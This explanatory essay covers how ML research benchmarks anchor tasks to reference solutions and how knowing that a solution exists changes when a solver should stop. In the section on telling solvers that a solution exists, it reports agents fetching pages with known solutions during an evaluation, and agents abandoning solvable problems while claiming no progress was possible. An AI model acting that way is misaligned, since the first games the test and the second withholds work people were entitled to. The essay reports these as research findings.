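# Guaranteed feasibility in machine learning research tasks built around reference solutions

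## How machine learning research tasks are built around a known solution

Machine learning researchers look for better ways to make computers learn from data. They propose a change to a model or its training, write the code, run the experiment and compare the result with earlier ones. Language models can now do much of this work. An *agent* is a language model that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a code runner. Research groups have built sets of tasks, called benchmarks, to measure how well agents do research.

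For most of these tasks, the designers already have a working solution, the *reference solution*, which they use to check the task and set its scale. An agent starting such a task is therefore assured, whether or not anyone states it, that some method reaches the target. This assurance is *guaranteed feasibility*. Researchers starting a real project lack it, because their idea may not work and finding that out may take months.

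How much the assurance covers depends on how the designers made the task.

### Making a task

Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *ResearchGym*, describe the process step by step. They began with 1,387 papers that had won highlight, oral or spotlight places at large conferences in 2025. A language model pulled facts from each paper, such as whether the code was public and how much GPU memory the experiments needed. Filters on those facts left 90 papers, and from these the team picked five by hand. (Drawing tasks from published successes leaves out all the projects that failed, which matters later.)

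For each of the five papers, they removed the paper's own method from its code but kept the datasets, the evaluation scripts, and the *baselines*, which are the older methods the paper had set out to beat. An agent gets the stripped code, a description of the goal with the baseline scores, a results table with blanks for its own method, a grading script it can run at any time, and a budget, which was 12 hours and $10 of model use in the main runs.

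The team then tested the task by putting the withheld method back and running it, which reproduced the paper's published scores with small deviations. They also checked by hand that the starter code ran and contained no hint of the method.

*MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) requires each of its 140 tasks to pass this kind of check. In each task, the agent may edit only one part of a codebase, such as the training objective. The designers rewrite every baseline within that part, and each must reproduce its published performance. If one fails, they reject and revise the setup. When they shrink an experiment to save compute, the smaller version must still rank the baselines in the published order.

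### From a result to a score

Raw results don't compare across tasks: one task reports accuracy, another forecasting error. Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2025), in *MLRC-BENCH*, a set of seven competitions from machine learning conferences, put them on one scale by measuring how much of the distance from baseline to reference the agent has covered:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{agent} - \text{baseline}}{\text{reference} - \text{baseline}}$$

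Suppose the baseline reaches an accuracy of 0.60 and the reference 0.80. An agent at 0.70 has closed 0.10 of the 0.20 gap, so it scores 0.5. An agent at 0.55 scores −0.25, and one at 0.85 scores 1.25. MLRC-BENCH multiplies these scores by 100 to give percentages. On a task about making a model forget part of its training data, one agent scored −94.7, which means it fell below the baseline by almost as much as the reference exceeds it. The best agent in that early 2025 round averaged 9.3, though this figure is now out of date.

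ResearchGym's results show why subtracting the baseline matters. Garikaparthi and colleagues report the agent's score divided by the reference score. On their continual learning task, where a model has to learn new classes without losing the old ones, the best of three runs reached an accuracy of 80.42 against a reference of 88.01. The ratio is 0.91, which looks like near success. But the baseline, whose code the agent was given, reaches 86.75, so the agent made the result worse, and the formula above gives a score of about −5. The team acknowledges this weakness of the ratio.

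The −5 shows a weakness in the other formula too. The reference beat the baseline by only 1.26 points, and dividing by such a small gap magnifies every shortfall. *NatureBench* (2026), which scores agents on 90 tasks from papers in the Nature family of journals, reports a related problem with its own normalised gap, where a few very large shortfalls pull every agent's mean far below its median. An average over tasks can therefore depend heavily on a few of them.

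### Three kinds of anchor

The thing a designer grades against is the *anchor*. In the formula it is the reference term, and designers get it from three places.

Some tasks are built around a published result. Lupidi, Gauri and colleagues (2026) built 20 tasks this way in *AIRS-Bench*, each from a problem, a dataset, a metric and the best score they could find in the literature. They confirmed the score in the cited paper, made sure that the metric and data split matched, and replaced the score if they found a better one. Checking the published record gives good grounds for believing that someone reached the score, but weaker grounds than a rerun inside the task, which ResearchGym adds.

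Other benchmarks use recorded human performance as the reference. MLRC-BENCH uses the top human entry in each competition. MLE-bench, a widely used set of 75 contests from the data science site Kaggle, awards an agent the medal that its result would have earned on the contest's leaderboard. Because the leaderboard records many other attempts, a designer can tell where an agent would have placed as well as whether it would have won. This comparison is harder when the original test data are missing. In that case, Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues create a new test set from the development data and rerun the top human solution on it, if they can obtain that solution.

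The third source is a solution written for the evaluation. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) describes a pipeline in which an agent invents the benchmark tasks and each task must include a deterministic reference solution. Before admitting a task, the pipeline runs that solution in the real task container and grades it with the real verifier. This proves that the task works more directly than any published number does. But the same agent wrote both the task and the solution, so the run shows that the two are compatible, not whether the target is hard or worth reaching.

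Grading methods vary widely across benchmarks. Of the 20 benchmarks that Lyu and colleagues compared, four grade against baselines, two against the best published result and two by medals. The rest use leaderboards, expert solutions, rubrics and other measures.

### What the reference settles

A reference solution helps task designers in three ways. First, it exposes broken tasks, because if a method known to work scores badly, something is wrong with the data, the code or the grader. Second, it makes grading possible without a panel of judges. In *Into the Unknown*, by contrast, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) used open problems with no reference answer and had to write detailed rubrics with the scientists who proposed the problems. Third, it makes scores easier to interpret. A reader learns little from an accuracy of 0.70 without knowing that a simple method gets 0.60 and a good one 0.80.

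A reference solution that has reached the target score inside the task shows that the score is achievable and that the grader can measure it. If that run also stayed within the agent's hardware and time limits, it shows that the finished solution can run within them.

The running time of a finished program does not include the time it took to find the solution, such as the weeks its authors spent on ideas that failed. *InnoGym* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) draws its tasks from problems that typically take people between a week and a year, and gives agents 12 hours. MLRC-BENCH allows 5 hours and 50 steps per attempt. It doubles both for rainfall prediction because the baseline there takes longer to train, but this adjustment does not account for the time needed to discover a method. Lupidi and colleagues gave every AIRS-Bench task 24 hours on one H200, a high-end GPU, and suspect that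 some of the tasks needed more.

The targets may still be within reach, since agents write code much faster than people do and there is no known rate for converting a human year of work into agent hours. But the reference solution doesn't establish that an agent can reach the target in the time allowed, so a miss is hard to interpret. The agent may not have been good enough, or the target may have been impossible for any agent of its kind in that time.

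Tasks built around a known human result can differ widely in how often agents match it. *When AI Designs AI* (2026) compared 72 experimental configurations of agents with the best human result on each of six tasks. Ten configurations matched or beat that result, eight of them on a single task, GoEmotions. On three of the six tasks, none did.

The guarantee is also limited to the reference score. In MLS-Bench, agents receive the complete code of all the baselines, including the strongest, so an agent could match the reference by submitting that code unchanged. The task is to beat the reference, and the designers have no existing solution that shows this can be done.

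### Solved, improvable and exploratory tasks

Zhang, Xu and colleagues have a vocabulary for this. They give each solution a value V, the product of a validity check C (1 if the solution is valid, 0 if it isn't) and a rating R of how well it does the job. They then sort tasks by comparing the solutions people already know with the best possible value:

- A *solved* task has a known solution that is valid and optimal.
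- An *improvable* task has a valid known solution, but no known solution is optimal.
- An *exploratory* task has no known valid solution. Unproved mathematical conjectures belong here.

A task's type depends on how its goal is written. In SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs, a fix counts if it passes a set of tests. The human fix passes them all, so the task is solved. If the goal were instead to pass the tests with as few edits as possible, the same task might be improvable, because a fix with fewer edits might exist.

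InnoGym contains only improvable tasks. The team started with 197 candidates, required each to have at least one reference solution and a working evaluator, and ended with 18. They excluded solved tasks because these leave no room for a better score, and exploratory tasks because these lack a human baseline or a reliable way to check answers and so could not be graded. This rule is sensible for a benchmark, but it removes the very tasks on which an agent would have no assurance of success.

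Calling a task improvable means that something better than the best known solution exists, but for most such tasks nobody knows the optimum. In practice, the label means that people have a solution and expect a better one. One InnoGym task is to pack circles into a unit square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The best known total on its leaderboard was 2.635, and one agent came within 0.008 of it. InnoGym counts a gain only when an agent passes the best known value. If no better packing exists, the task was already solved and no agent could have achieved a positive gain.

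### The reference is not the ceiling

The *score ceiling* is the best score that anyone could attain on a task. ResearchGym calls its reference a "soft upper bound", and one run exceeded it, scoring 0.589 against the original paper's 0.463 on a task about explaining a model's predictions from time series.

AIRS-Bench gives the clearest view of the space above the reference, because its scoring formula includes the theoretical optimum. Lupidi and colleagues first transform each raw score s into

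$$\phi(s) = -\log_{10}|s - s_{\text{opt}}|$$

where $s_{\text{opt}}$ is the perfect score, 1 for accuracy and 0 for error. They then apply the usual formula to the transformed values, with the worst run by any agent as the zero point and the published best as 1. The logarithm makes each tenfold cut in the remaining error count the same, so going from 0.9 to 0.99 earns as much as going from 0.99 to 0.999. A side effect of the zero point is that one very bad run by anybody raises everyone else's score on that task.

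MLS-Bench leaves room at the top in a different way. Its worst baseline scores 0, its best baseline 0.5, and the theoretical bound, where there is one, scores 1. Here is how the three scales treat the earlier example, with a low point of 0.60, a reference of 0.80 and a perfect score of 1:

| Scale | Agent at 0.70 | Agent at 0.80 (equal to the reference) | Agent at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLRC-BENCH, Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
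| AIRS-Bench, Lupidi and colleagues | 0.42 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| MLS-Bench, Lyu and colleagues | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

So a score of 0.5 can mean halfway to the reference on one benchmark and level with it on another.

In the first AIRS-Bench runs, 14 agents tried each task at least ten times. On 4 of the 20 tasks, at least one run beat the best published human result. Two of the four use SICK, a dataset of sentence pairs. One is to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, and the best run reached an accuracy of 0.931, compared with a published 0.905. The other is to rate how similar the sentences are, and the correlation with human ratings rose from 0.85 to 0.89. On WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, accuracy rose from 0.85 to 0.88. On the fourth task, forecasting ride-share data, the error fell from 1.185 to 1.153. None of the four results reached the theoretical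 limit.

The agents beat the best published results on these tasks, but nobody seems to have tried very hard to improve those results before. The published SICK accuracy came from ordinary fine-tuning of a single model, while the agent combined two larger models with a third step that learned how to weigh them. The published ride-share figure came from a general forecasting model that had not been tuned on that dataset.

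Later agents did better. The agent in *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) beat the best published result on 6 of the 20 tasks. *AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari and colleagues, 2026) raised its agent's average normalised score from 0.684 to 0.729 by having a model choose which candidate solutions to run. That average was still below 1, the level of the published results, but on WinoGrande the agent reached 94.1%, compared with 90.4% for an earlier agent and about 85% for the original anchor.

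It is unknown how far a solution could improve on 94.1%. The formula sets the optimum at 100%, but the highest achievable score may be lower because test sets often contain mislabelled or ambiguous items. An agent scoring below the 94.1% anchor can be sure that a better solution exists, but above it the agent, like any other researcher, has no such guarantee.

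## What it is worth to know that a solution exists

A researcher who knows that a solution exists can treat a failed attempt as a reason to try again, while one who doesn't know has to decide after each failure whether another hour of work is worthwhile.

### When to stop

Suppose a solver, human or machine, is working on a single approach that is feasible with probability p. If the approach is feasible, the solver succeeds at a constant rate of r per hour, so each hour of work has the same chance of success as the one before. If it is infeasible, the solver never succeeds. A success is worth V and an hour of work costs c.

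After t hours, a feasible approach has a chance of $e^{-rt}$ of not having succeeded yet, while an infeasible approach is certain not to have succeeded. By Bayes' rule, a solver who has worked t hours without success should believe that the approach is feasible with probability

$$q(t) = \frac{p\,e^{-rt}}{p\,e^{-rt} + 1 - p}$$

The next hour of work is worth roughly $q r V$, the chance of success times its value. The solver should carry on while this exceeds c, and stop when belief has fallen to

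$$q^* = \frac{c}{rV}$$

It is enough to look one hour ahead, because belief only falls while success fails to come. An hour that isn't worth its cost now won't be worth it later either. Solving for the stopping time gives

$$t^* = \frac{1}{r}\ln\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{rV-c}{c}\right)$$

Suppose r = 0.1, V = 100 and c = 2. The threshold is then 2/(0.1 × 100) = 0.2, and a solver who starts at p = 0.5 should stop after about 13.9 hours. Other starting points give very different answers:

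| Starting probability p | Hours before stopping | Chance of dropping a feasible approach |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.3 | 5.4 | 58% |
| 0.5 | 13.9 | 25% |
| 0.8 | 27.7 | 6% |
| 0.99 | 59.8 | 0.25% |
| 1 | never stops | 0% |

The largest change in the table comes at the last step, from 0.99 to 1. A solver with a starting belief of 0.99 leaves after 60 hours, but with a starting belief of 1 the formula gives 1 for every t, so no amount of failure counts as evidence against the approach.

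The value of knowing which approaches are feasible follows from the same numbers. A solver who starts at 0.5 and follows the rule succeeds on 75% of the feasible approaches, spending an average of 7.5 hours on each and netting an average of 60. The solver spends 13.9 hours on each infeasible approach, for a loss of 27.7. With half of each kind, the average gain is 16.1 per approach. A solver who knew in advance which approaches were feasible would skip the others and net an average of 80 on each feasible one (100 minus 20 for an average of ten hours' work). That averages 40 across all approaches, 23.9 more than without the knowledge.

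So knowing whether an approach can succeed is worth about 24 per approach, or 12 hours of work. Nearly 14 of that comes from not spending time on approaches that cannot succeed (false continuation), and the other 10 comes from not giving up on approaches that could have succeeded (false abandonment). On a benchmark where every task is feasible, only false abandonment is possible, and a solver who trusts the guarantee avoids it.

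### When the difficulty is unknown

The claim that an assured solver never stops assumes that the solver knows r, but researchers aren't told r. Suppose the solver is certain that the approach works but thinks the rate is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.01 per hour. At the slower rate, an hour of work is worth only 1, half its cost. Each hour of failure makes the slower rate more likely. After about 23.1 hours, the expected rate falls to 0.02, where the expected value of another hour only equals its cost, so the solver stops. In this example, the guarantee extends the search from 13.9 hours to 23.1.

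Economists have studied both kinds of doubt, often as *bandit* problems, named after slot machines, in which a player chooses among options with unknown payoffs. *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Keller, Rady and Cripps, 2005) analyses players who choose between two options, one of which might pay off, but only after a random time of the kind used above. The paper is mainly about groups in which players can learn from one another's experiments. Each player then has a reason to leave the experimenting to others, so the group experiments too little.

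*Dynamic Research-and-Development Competition with Learning* (Malueg and Tsutsui, 1997) models competing firms that are unsure of the rate itself because they don't know how easy an innovation will be. As time passes without success, they grow more pessimistic, cut their spending and may leave the race.

Choi (1991), in *Dynamic R&D Competition under "Hazard Rate" Uncertainty*, describes two effects on a firm when a rival reaches an intermediate stage first. The firm becomes more likely to lose the race, but it also learns that the project may be easier than it feared. A published score that an agent has to match gives the agent the same encouraging evidence without the risk of losing a race.

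Knowing more about feasibility doesn't always help a solver who has rivals. *Startups and Upstarts* (Awaya and Krishna, 2019) models a race between a startup and an established firm that knows more about whether the innovation is feasible. In one equilibrium, the less informed startup wins more often and earns a higher expected profit than the firm. The figure of 24 above is therefore the value to a solver working alone.

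### Feasible tasks still contain dead ends

A reference solution shows that at least one approach to the task works. The agent doesn't know which one, so it can still spend most of its time on approaches that fail. Scientific American's *No, AI didn't just solve the thorniest problem in math* describes how Anthropic's model Claude reached a mathematical result after trying 650 ideas that didn't work, with 60 subordinate copies of Claude vetting the ideas.

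The stopping rule therefore applies separately to the task and to each approach. Suppose that r is still 0.1 and c is still 2, that the solver can always think of another approach at a cost of 10, and that each new approach has an independent 0.5 chance of being feasible. Some approach is then sure to work. The expected cost is lowest if the solver spends up to about 11.5 hours on each approach. The solver then tries about three approaches on average, at a total cost of about 83. Since success is worth 100, the solver should never abandon the task, but should abandon any single approach sooner than in the first example, where there was nothing else to try.

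Wu (2026), in *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, analyzes a solver who knows neither which approaches are valid nor how hard the problem is. If an attempt fails, the approach may be flawed, which is a reason to drop it, or the problem may be hard, in which case a good approach might need more time.

Wu proves that the best policy alternates between trying new approaches and returning to abandoned ones. After several approaches have failed, the solver has more reason to think that the problem is hard, so the first approach's early failure is weaker evidence against that approach. If the solver knows the difficulty from the start, the best policy never returns to an abandoned approach. Wu also finds that, over time, the solver should put more effort into existing approaches before looking for a new one.

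In real research, a run of failures may mean that nothing would have worked. A reference solution rules out this explanation, so an agent on a benchmark can diagnose its failures more easily than a researcher with the same run of failures.

Instructions can also ask a model to persist with a task but set aside a failing approach much sooner. OpenAI's *Prompt Used for "A Proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture"* is the full text given to GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra before it proved a 1970s conjecture about covering a network with loops. OpenAI asked the model to assume that a complete proof existed and to spend at least eight hours before considering giving up. But the model had to mark a route as blocked once it stalled at a missing step as hard as a theorem, and could reopen the route only with a new mechanism.

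### What gives the guarantee away

Designers rarely need to write that a task can be done, because the materials imply it. A target score suggests that somebody has reached it, which raises p. A time limit suggests that the designers consider the time sufficient, which raises the agent's estimate of r. (The limits described earlier are a poor guide to this.)

The supplied files narrow the choice of approach. ResearchGym provides the dataset and the grader, and the limit on edits in MLS-Bench suggests that the improvement lies in the editable part. A researcher starting a project has to choose the dataset and the measure of success, and may find months later that no change to the component they chose to work on could have helped.

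The way designers build the tasks suggests that these cues raise p and r, but measuring the effect would require removing the cues one at a time and seeing how long agents persist.

### From a benchmark score to a real workload

The guarantee also distorts estimates of how much work an agent would get done elsewhere. If an agent solves 60% of feasible tasks and takes 4 hours per attempt, it achieves 0.6/4 = 0.15 successes per hour on the benchmark. If only 30% of real tasks are feasible and the agent spends 20 hours on each infeasible one, it would average 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 successes and 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 20 = 15.2 hours per task. That is about 0.012 successes per hour, less than a twelfth of the benchmark figure.

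For a share f of feasible tasks, a solve rate s, h hours per feasible task and w hours per infeasible task, the formula is

$$\text{successes per hour} = \frac{f s}{f h + (1-f) w}$$

The 30% is an assumption, and the next section turns to measured failure rates. But even with f fixed, the result depends heavily on how quickly the agent gives up on infeasible tasks:

| Hours spent on each infeasible task | Successes per hour |
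|---|---|
| 0 | 0.150 |
| 4 | 0.045 |
| 10 | 0.022 |
| 20 | 0.012 |

An agent that recognised infeasible tasks at once would keep its full benchmark rate.

In the example, the agent spends 20 hours on infeasible tasks, which is longer than its results on feasible tasks would suggest. It fails on 40% of the feasible tasks and averages 4 hours per attempt, so its failed attempts can't average more than 10 hours, even if its successes take no time. An agent that can't tell feasible tasks from infeasible ones should give up on both at the same point, so it must be stopping later in the real work than it did on the benchmark, most likely because the benchmark had a time limit and the real work doesn't. Keeping the limit would hold the yield at 0.022 or above, but the agent would also miss some feasible tasks that need longer.

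### Is the comparison with people fair?

The guarantee that a solution exists matters when comparing agents with people, because on many benchmarks the people who set the human baseline did not have it. The researchers whose papers Garikaparthi and colleagues turned into tasks had to find out whether their methods would work, while the agent starts out knowing that some method does. In a Kaggle contest, most entrants know from the leaderboard that a higher score is possible, but the leader doesn't. Only people who attempt the finished task under the agent's own instructions have the same guarantee.

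A benchmark that gives people and agents the same feasible tasks can still hide a large difference in how they perform on real workloads. Suppose a person solves 60% of feasible tasks at 4 hours per attempt, and an agent solves the same share at 2 hours. The agent is twice as productive on the benchmark. Now suppose only 30% of tasks in the real workload are feasible, and the person drops infeasible tasks after 6 hours while the agent drops them after 20. The person then achieves 0.033 successes per hour and the agent 0.012, so the ranking reverses.

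Some evidence suggests that people and language models differ in this way. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, reanalysed attempts by people and several language models at the same 400 visual puzzles. On a given puzzle, people's successful attempts lasted about 27% longer than their failed ones, whereas the language models wrote longer reasoning when they failed. One reading is that people drop some attempts early when they seem hopeless, while the models keep going.

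A second set of puzzles, on intuitive reasoning, showed the same pattern. A third, on logical relations, showed it only partly, since the models' successful attempts were also the longer ones when Wang analysed them separately. The models date from 2025 or earlier and reasoned in writing without a research agent's tools. The study compares success with failure on puzzles that have solutions, so it can't show how long either group would spend on an unsolvable puzzle.

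Another defence is that most machine learning tasks aim for a better score, and a score has no sharp line between feasible and infeasible. An agent that misses the reference may still beat the baseline, so its hours weren't wasted. The calculation above is therefore too harsh for such tasks. With a graded score, p depends on the target. It is high for a small gain and lower for a large one, and the solver should stop when the expected improvement from another hour no longer justifies the time.

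But the line does not disappear completely. A real research idea may bring no improvement at all, whereas a reference solution that beats the baseline shows that some improvement is possible on the task as a whole. Rewards also tend to come in steps, such as the medals in MLE-bench or a new record in InnoGym, and each step is either achievable or not.

### Telling solvers that a solution exists

The cleanest test of the guarantee would hold the task fixed and change only what the solver is told about it. Payne and Duggan (2011) came close in *Giving up problem solving*. They told people accurately how likely a problem was to be solvable, then gave them unsolvable water jar problems, in which the aim is to measure out an exact amount of water using jars of fixed sizes. Across three experiments, people spent longer on these problems when the stated probability was higher, as the stopping rule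 predicts.

People also spent longer on problems with more possible states. This is consistent with the rule, but the rule doesn't always predict it. Success takes longer in a larger problem, so an hour of failure is weaker evidence of infeasibility, but the next hour is also less likely to bring success. With the earlier numbers, halving r from 0.2 to 0.1 lengthens the search from 11.0 to 13.9 hours, but halving it again to 0.05 shortens the search to 8.1 hours.

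Knowing that a solution exists has a different effect when the solver can ask for it. *On the prospect of knowing* reports four experiments in which Canadian university students solved anagrams. Those who knew they would receive the answers after they stopped trying gave up sooner, and they did not seem to be aware of the effect. Agents with web access can similarly look up a solution instead of working one out. In *OpenFrontiers*, Yao, Wang and Zhang (2026) gave seven agents 40 recently solved mathematics problems. Of the 181 solutions that agents produced with live web access, 167 came from attempts that had fetched a page with a known solution.

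For agents working without such help, the best-known case is OpenAI's instruction to assume that a proof exists. The conjecture was still open, so OpenAI was setting p to 1 without evidence. The model did find a proof, but OpenAI had also told it to use up to 64 agents in parallel, to keep launching new rounds, and not to answer that the problem was open. The published document contains only the prompt and includes no run without the assumption, so readers can't tell from it how much the assumption contributed. If the conjecture had been false, the same instruction would have encouraged the agents to keep looking for a proof that didn't exist.

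The mathematician Andrew Sutherland, quoted in Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*, thinks most of the prompt serves to make the model put in the effort. He also suggests that a reputation for difficulty can be self-fulfilling, because experts and students spend less time on a problem they believe is hard. Under the stopping rule, a solver never starts if p is low enough, so an easy proof can go unfound for decades.

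*Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) uses a weaker instruction in its tests of language models on randomly sampled conjectures. In a second round, the researchers told the model not to infer that a conjecture was unsolvable just because people had labelled it open. They also gave it notes from a first attempt and removed web search, so any progress in that round could have come from the notes rather than the instruction.

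Yao and colleagues varied how long agents persisted. Without prompting to continue, three of the agents ended their attempts after a median of 0.3 to 4.1 minutes, out of the 180 allowed. When the team kept resuming the sessions and stating how much time remained, the agents solved more problems. Without web access, GPT-6.1-sol went from solving 2 of the 40 problems to 7, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 went from 0 to 4. All 40 problems had solutions, so at least some of the early exits were false abandonment. Four other agents, built on models with downloadable weights, gained little from the extra time, and one of them solved fewer problems. Most of Claude's resumed attempts stalled, with the agent repeating that no progress was possible. The experiment didn't test whether knowing that a solution existed would also have helped.

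Two other studies instead made it easier for a model to report that a task couldn't or shouldn't be done. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, retested four models on valid and impossible mechanics problems. They replaced the status "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asked the models to name and explain the defect. Three of the four models rejected significantly more impossible problems, but three of the four also solved fewer valid ones.

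The stopping rule would predict that second effect if the new wording lowered p, since a solver with more doubt gives up on more feasible tasks. Because Yang and Wang changed the label and the required explanation together, they can't say which of the two mattered. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026), the right response to a report of a non-existent bug was to leave the code alone. More reasoning effort raised the rate at which one model did this only from 61.5% to 65.8%, and rewording the prompt made a larger difference.

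None of these experiments covers machine learning research. Payne and Duggan's, the closest match, tested people on short puzzles, and the studies of agents either changed several things at once or changed something other than the assurance that a solution exists. A direct test would give agents the same research tasks with and without a sentence stating that a solution exists. It would include both feasible and infeasible tasks, because the sentence should help on the former and waste time on the latter. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), which studies mathematical problems, already provides part of the scoring method. It uses a language model to judge whether the solver ended up treating the problem as solvable, regardless of whether it was.

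## How often real research directions fail

No study seems to have measured the share of machine learning research tasks that are feasible, which the calculation above set at 30%. Measuring it would require following a random sample of ideas, including those that people dropped after an afternoon. The nearest evidence is counts of ideas that failed some test, and each count depends on the ideas tested and the test used.

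### Retesting published improvements

Researchers have published many changes meant to improve the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) rebuilt more than 40 of these changes in one codebase. They compared each with a standard Transformer of 223 million parameters, with the same training settings and roughly the same size or amount of computation. Most of the changes brought no meaningful improvement.

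Most of the changes that helped were small, made the model larger or slower, or came from people working in the same codebase the team used for the test. An idea's success may therefore depend partly on the code around it. The Universal Transformer, which applies one block of the network repeatedly, was claimed to beat the standard design. In the shared setup, its loss (an error measure, so lower is better) was 2.40, compared with 2.182 for the standard design. To rule out mistakes of their own, Narang and colleagues asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the rebuilt versions. Six replied, and all six confirmed that the code was right.

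Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, did the same for 19 newer changes on a model with 1.2 billion parameters. They trained the baseline with three random seeds to measure how much its average accuracy over 12 tests varies by chance. Six changes beat the baseline by more than two standard deviations of this variation, seven were indistinguishable from it, and six were worse. With 19 comparisons, a few will look good by chance, and only two gains remained after a correction for this. One of these changes, HybridNorm, failed to train on a 3-billion-parameter model with any of three seeds. The other, Softpick, had a gain of 0.9 percentage points.

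The failure rate is therefore 68% if success means an apparent gain, 89% if the gain must survive the correction, and 95% if the change must also train stably at the larger size. The two higher figures probably overstate the failures, since five gains survive a milder correction, compared with two under the stricter one. The team also didn't tune the settings for each change, and they picked the 19 changes to cover different parts of the network, not at random.

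How bad a failure looks also depends on the measure. Switching to sigmoid attention raised the loss by only 2.4% but cut accuracy by 16 points.

Somebody had already reported success with each of these ideas. Untried ideas presumably do worse.

### Testing ideas before publication

Software companies try out large numbers of untested ideas in A/B tests, which show a changed version of a product to a random share of users and compare them with the rest. *A/B Testing Intuition Busters* (Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer, 2022) reports how often these tests improved the measure they targeted. The success rate was about a third at Microsoft as a whole, 15% at its search engine Bing, around 10% at Booking.com, Netflix and Google's advertising business, and 8% for search at Airbnb. Between about 67% and 92% of the ideas therefore failed, even though employees had thought each one worth building.

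Low success rates also make the successes less trustworthy. Suppose 100 of 1,000 ideas really work, a test catches 80% of those, and 2.5% of the useless ones pass by luck. The company then sees about 80 real gains and 22 or 23 false ones, so more than a fifth of its apparent successes are false. A similar effect may partly explain what happened to the Transformer changes when other people retested them.

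*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025) provides the closest thing to a sample of untried research ideas. Si and colleagues randomly assigned each of 43 researchers an idea written by either an expert or a language model. The researchers carried out the ideas, and reviewers scored the results. Before execution, reviewers had given the language model's ideas a higher score for expected effectiveness, 6.00 against 4.83 for the experts' ideas. After execution, the scores were 4.13 for the model's ideas and 4.78 for the experts', according to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026). The overall score fell by 1.98 points for the model's ideas and by 0.63 for the experts'.

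These numbers don't give a failure rate, because a low review score doesn't mean that an idea was infeasible. They do show that people who read a proposal can be badly wrong about how it will turn out. (The ideas came from models that are now well out of date, so the gap between models and experts may have changed.)

Choosing between two ideas is no easier. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) showed experts pairs of ideas with the same goal and asked which had scored better on benchmarks. Experts in language processing were right 48.9% of the time, which is about chance. A language model trained for this task was right on 64.4% of the same pairs. If experts can't tell which idea will score better, a designer can't tell which tasks are feasible by reading them, and somebody has to run the experiments. Each of Zhao and colleagues'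 smaller runs took about 16 hours on eight accelerator chips.

### OpenAI's 4,000 problems

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, reporting solutions to, or progress on, 372 open problems in mathematics. It withdrew three of them the next day (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also disclosed that it had tried about 4,000 problems, a number companies seldom give.

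The model reported some result on about 9% of the problems. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as fully solved, with special cases solved in another 27%. The success rate is about 6% if only full solutions count.

Failure on the other 91% or 94% doesn't show that they were infeasible, partly because the model's budget was limited. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, and Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, notes that the model mostly worked from a single prompt. The release doesn't show what the same model would have done with a hundred times as long. At least one result in it, on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, did not come from the standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues take this to mean that it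 needed far more than three hours.

Another reason is that models improve. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) argues that a failure is evidence about one model on one date. Work on the Riemann hypothesis, which says that all the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function lie on a single line, shows how quickly such evidence can go out of date. In August 2026, an Anthropic employee asked Claude to attempt the problem. Claude didn't prove the hypothesis, but it did show that more than 66% of the zeros lie on the line, up from about 42%. In early October, OpenAI's result ruled out zeros in part of the region where they might have been, so the August attempt was not the limit of what models could do on the problem.

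Whether a problem is feasible also depends on its wording. Leech and colleagues count 78 counterexamples among the 372 results, each showing that a general claim is false. If OpenAI had asked for proofs of those claims, the model could never have produced a correct one. The model could succeed either way if asked to settle whether each claim was true. Some statements can be neither proved nor disproved from the usual axioms, but most well-posed conjectures presumably have an answer that somebody could find eventually. With unlimited time, the true infeasible share of the 4,000 might therefore be close to zero, and the 91% mainly reflects one model's budget.

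Machine learning differs here because its projects usually aim for an improvement. An experiment can test whether a change helps, and a negative result is a valid answer. Most benchmark tasks instead require making the change help, which may be impossible.

### Why published papers look so successful

Journals and conferences prefer papers in which something worked. *Negative results are disappearing from most disciplines and countries* (Fanelli, 2012) examined more than 4,600 papers across the sciences that tested a hypothesis. The share reporting support for the hypothesis rose from 70% in 1990 to 86% in 2007.

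That figure says little about how often hypotheses are right, because it mixes the success rate with the habits of authors and editors. Let f be the share of ideas that work, and let k be the chance that a failed idea reaches print, relative to the chance for one that worked. The share of published papers with a positive result is then

$$\frac{f}{f + (1-f)k}$$

Readers can't tell how often ideas fail from the share of published papers that are positive, because that share also depends on how often failures are published. If half of all ideas work and a failure is 16% as likely to be published as a success, 86% of papers are positive. The share is also 86% if only a fifth of ideas work and a failure is 4% as likely to be published.

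Some psychology papers, called *registered reports*, are accepted before anyone knows the results, because reviewers judge only the question and the plan. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) found that 44% of registered reports supported their first hypothesis, compared with 96% of ordinary psychology papers. Part of the gap may arise because many of the registered reports repeated earlier work that somebody had reason to doubt. The figures also may not carry over to machine learning, where researchers can often rerun an experiment with new settings until it works. Still, a gap of 52 points is hard to explain unless many negative results in ordinary psychology research go unreported.

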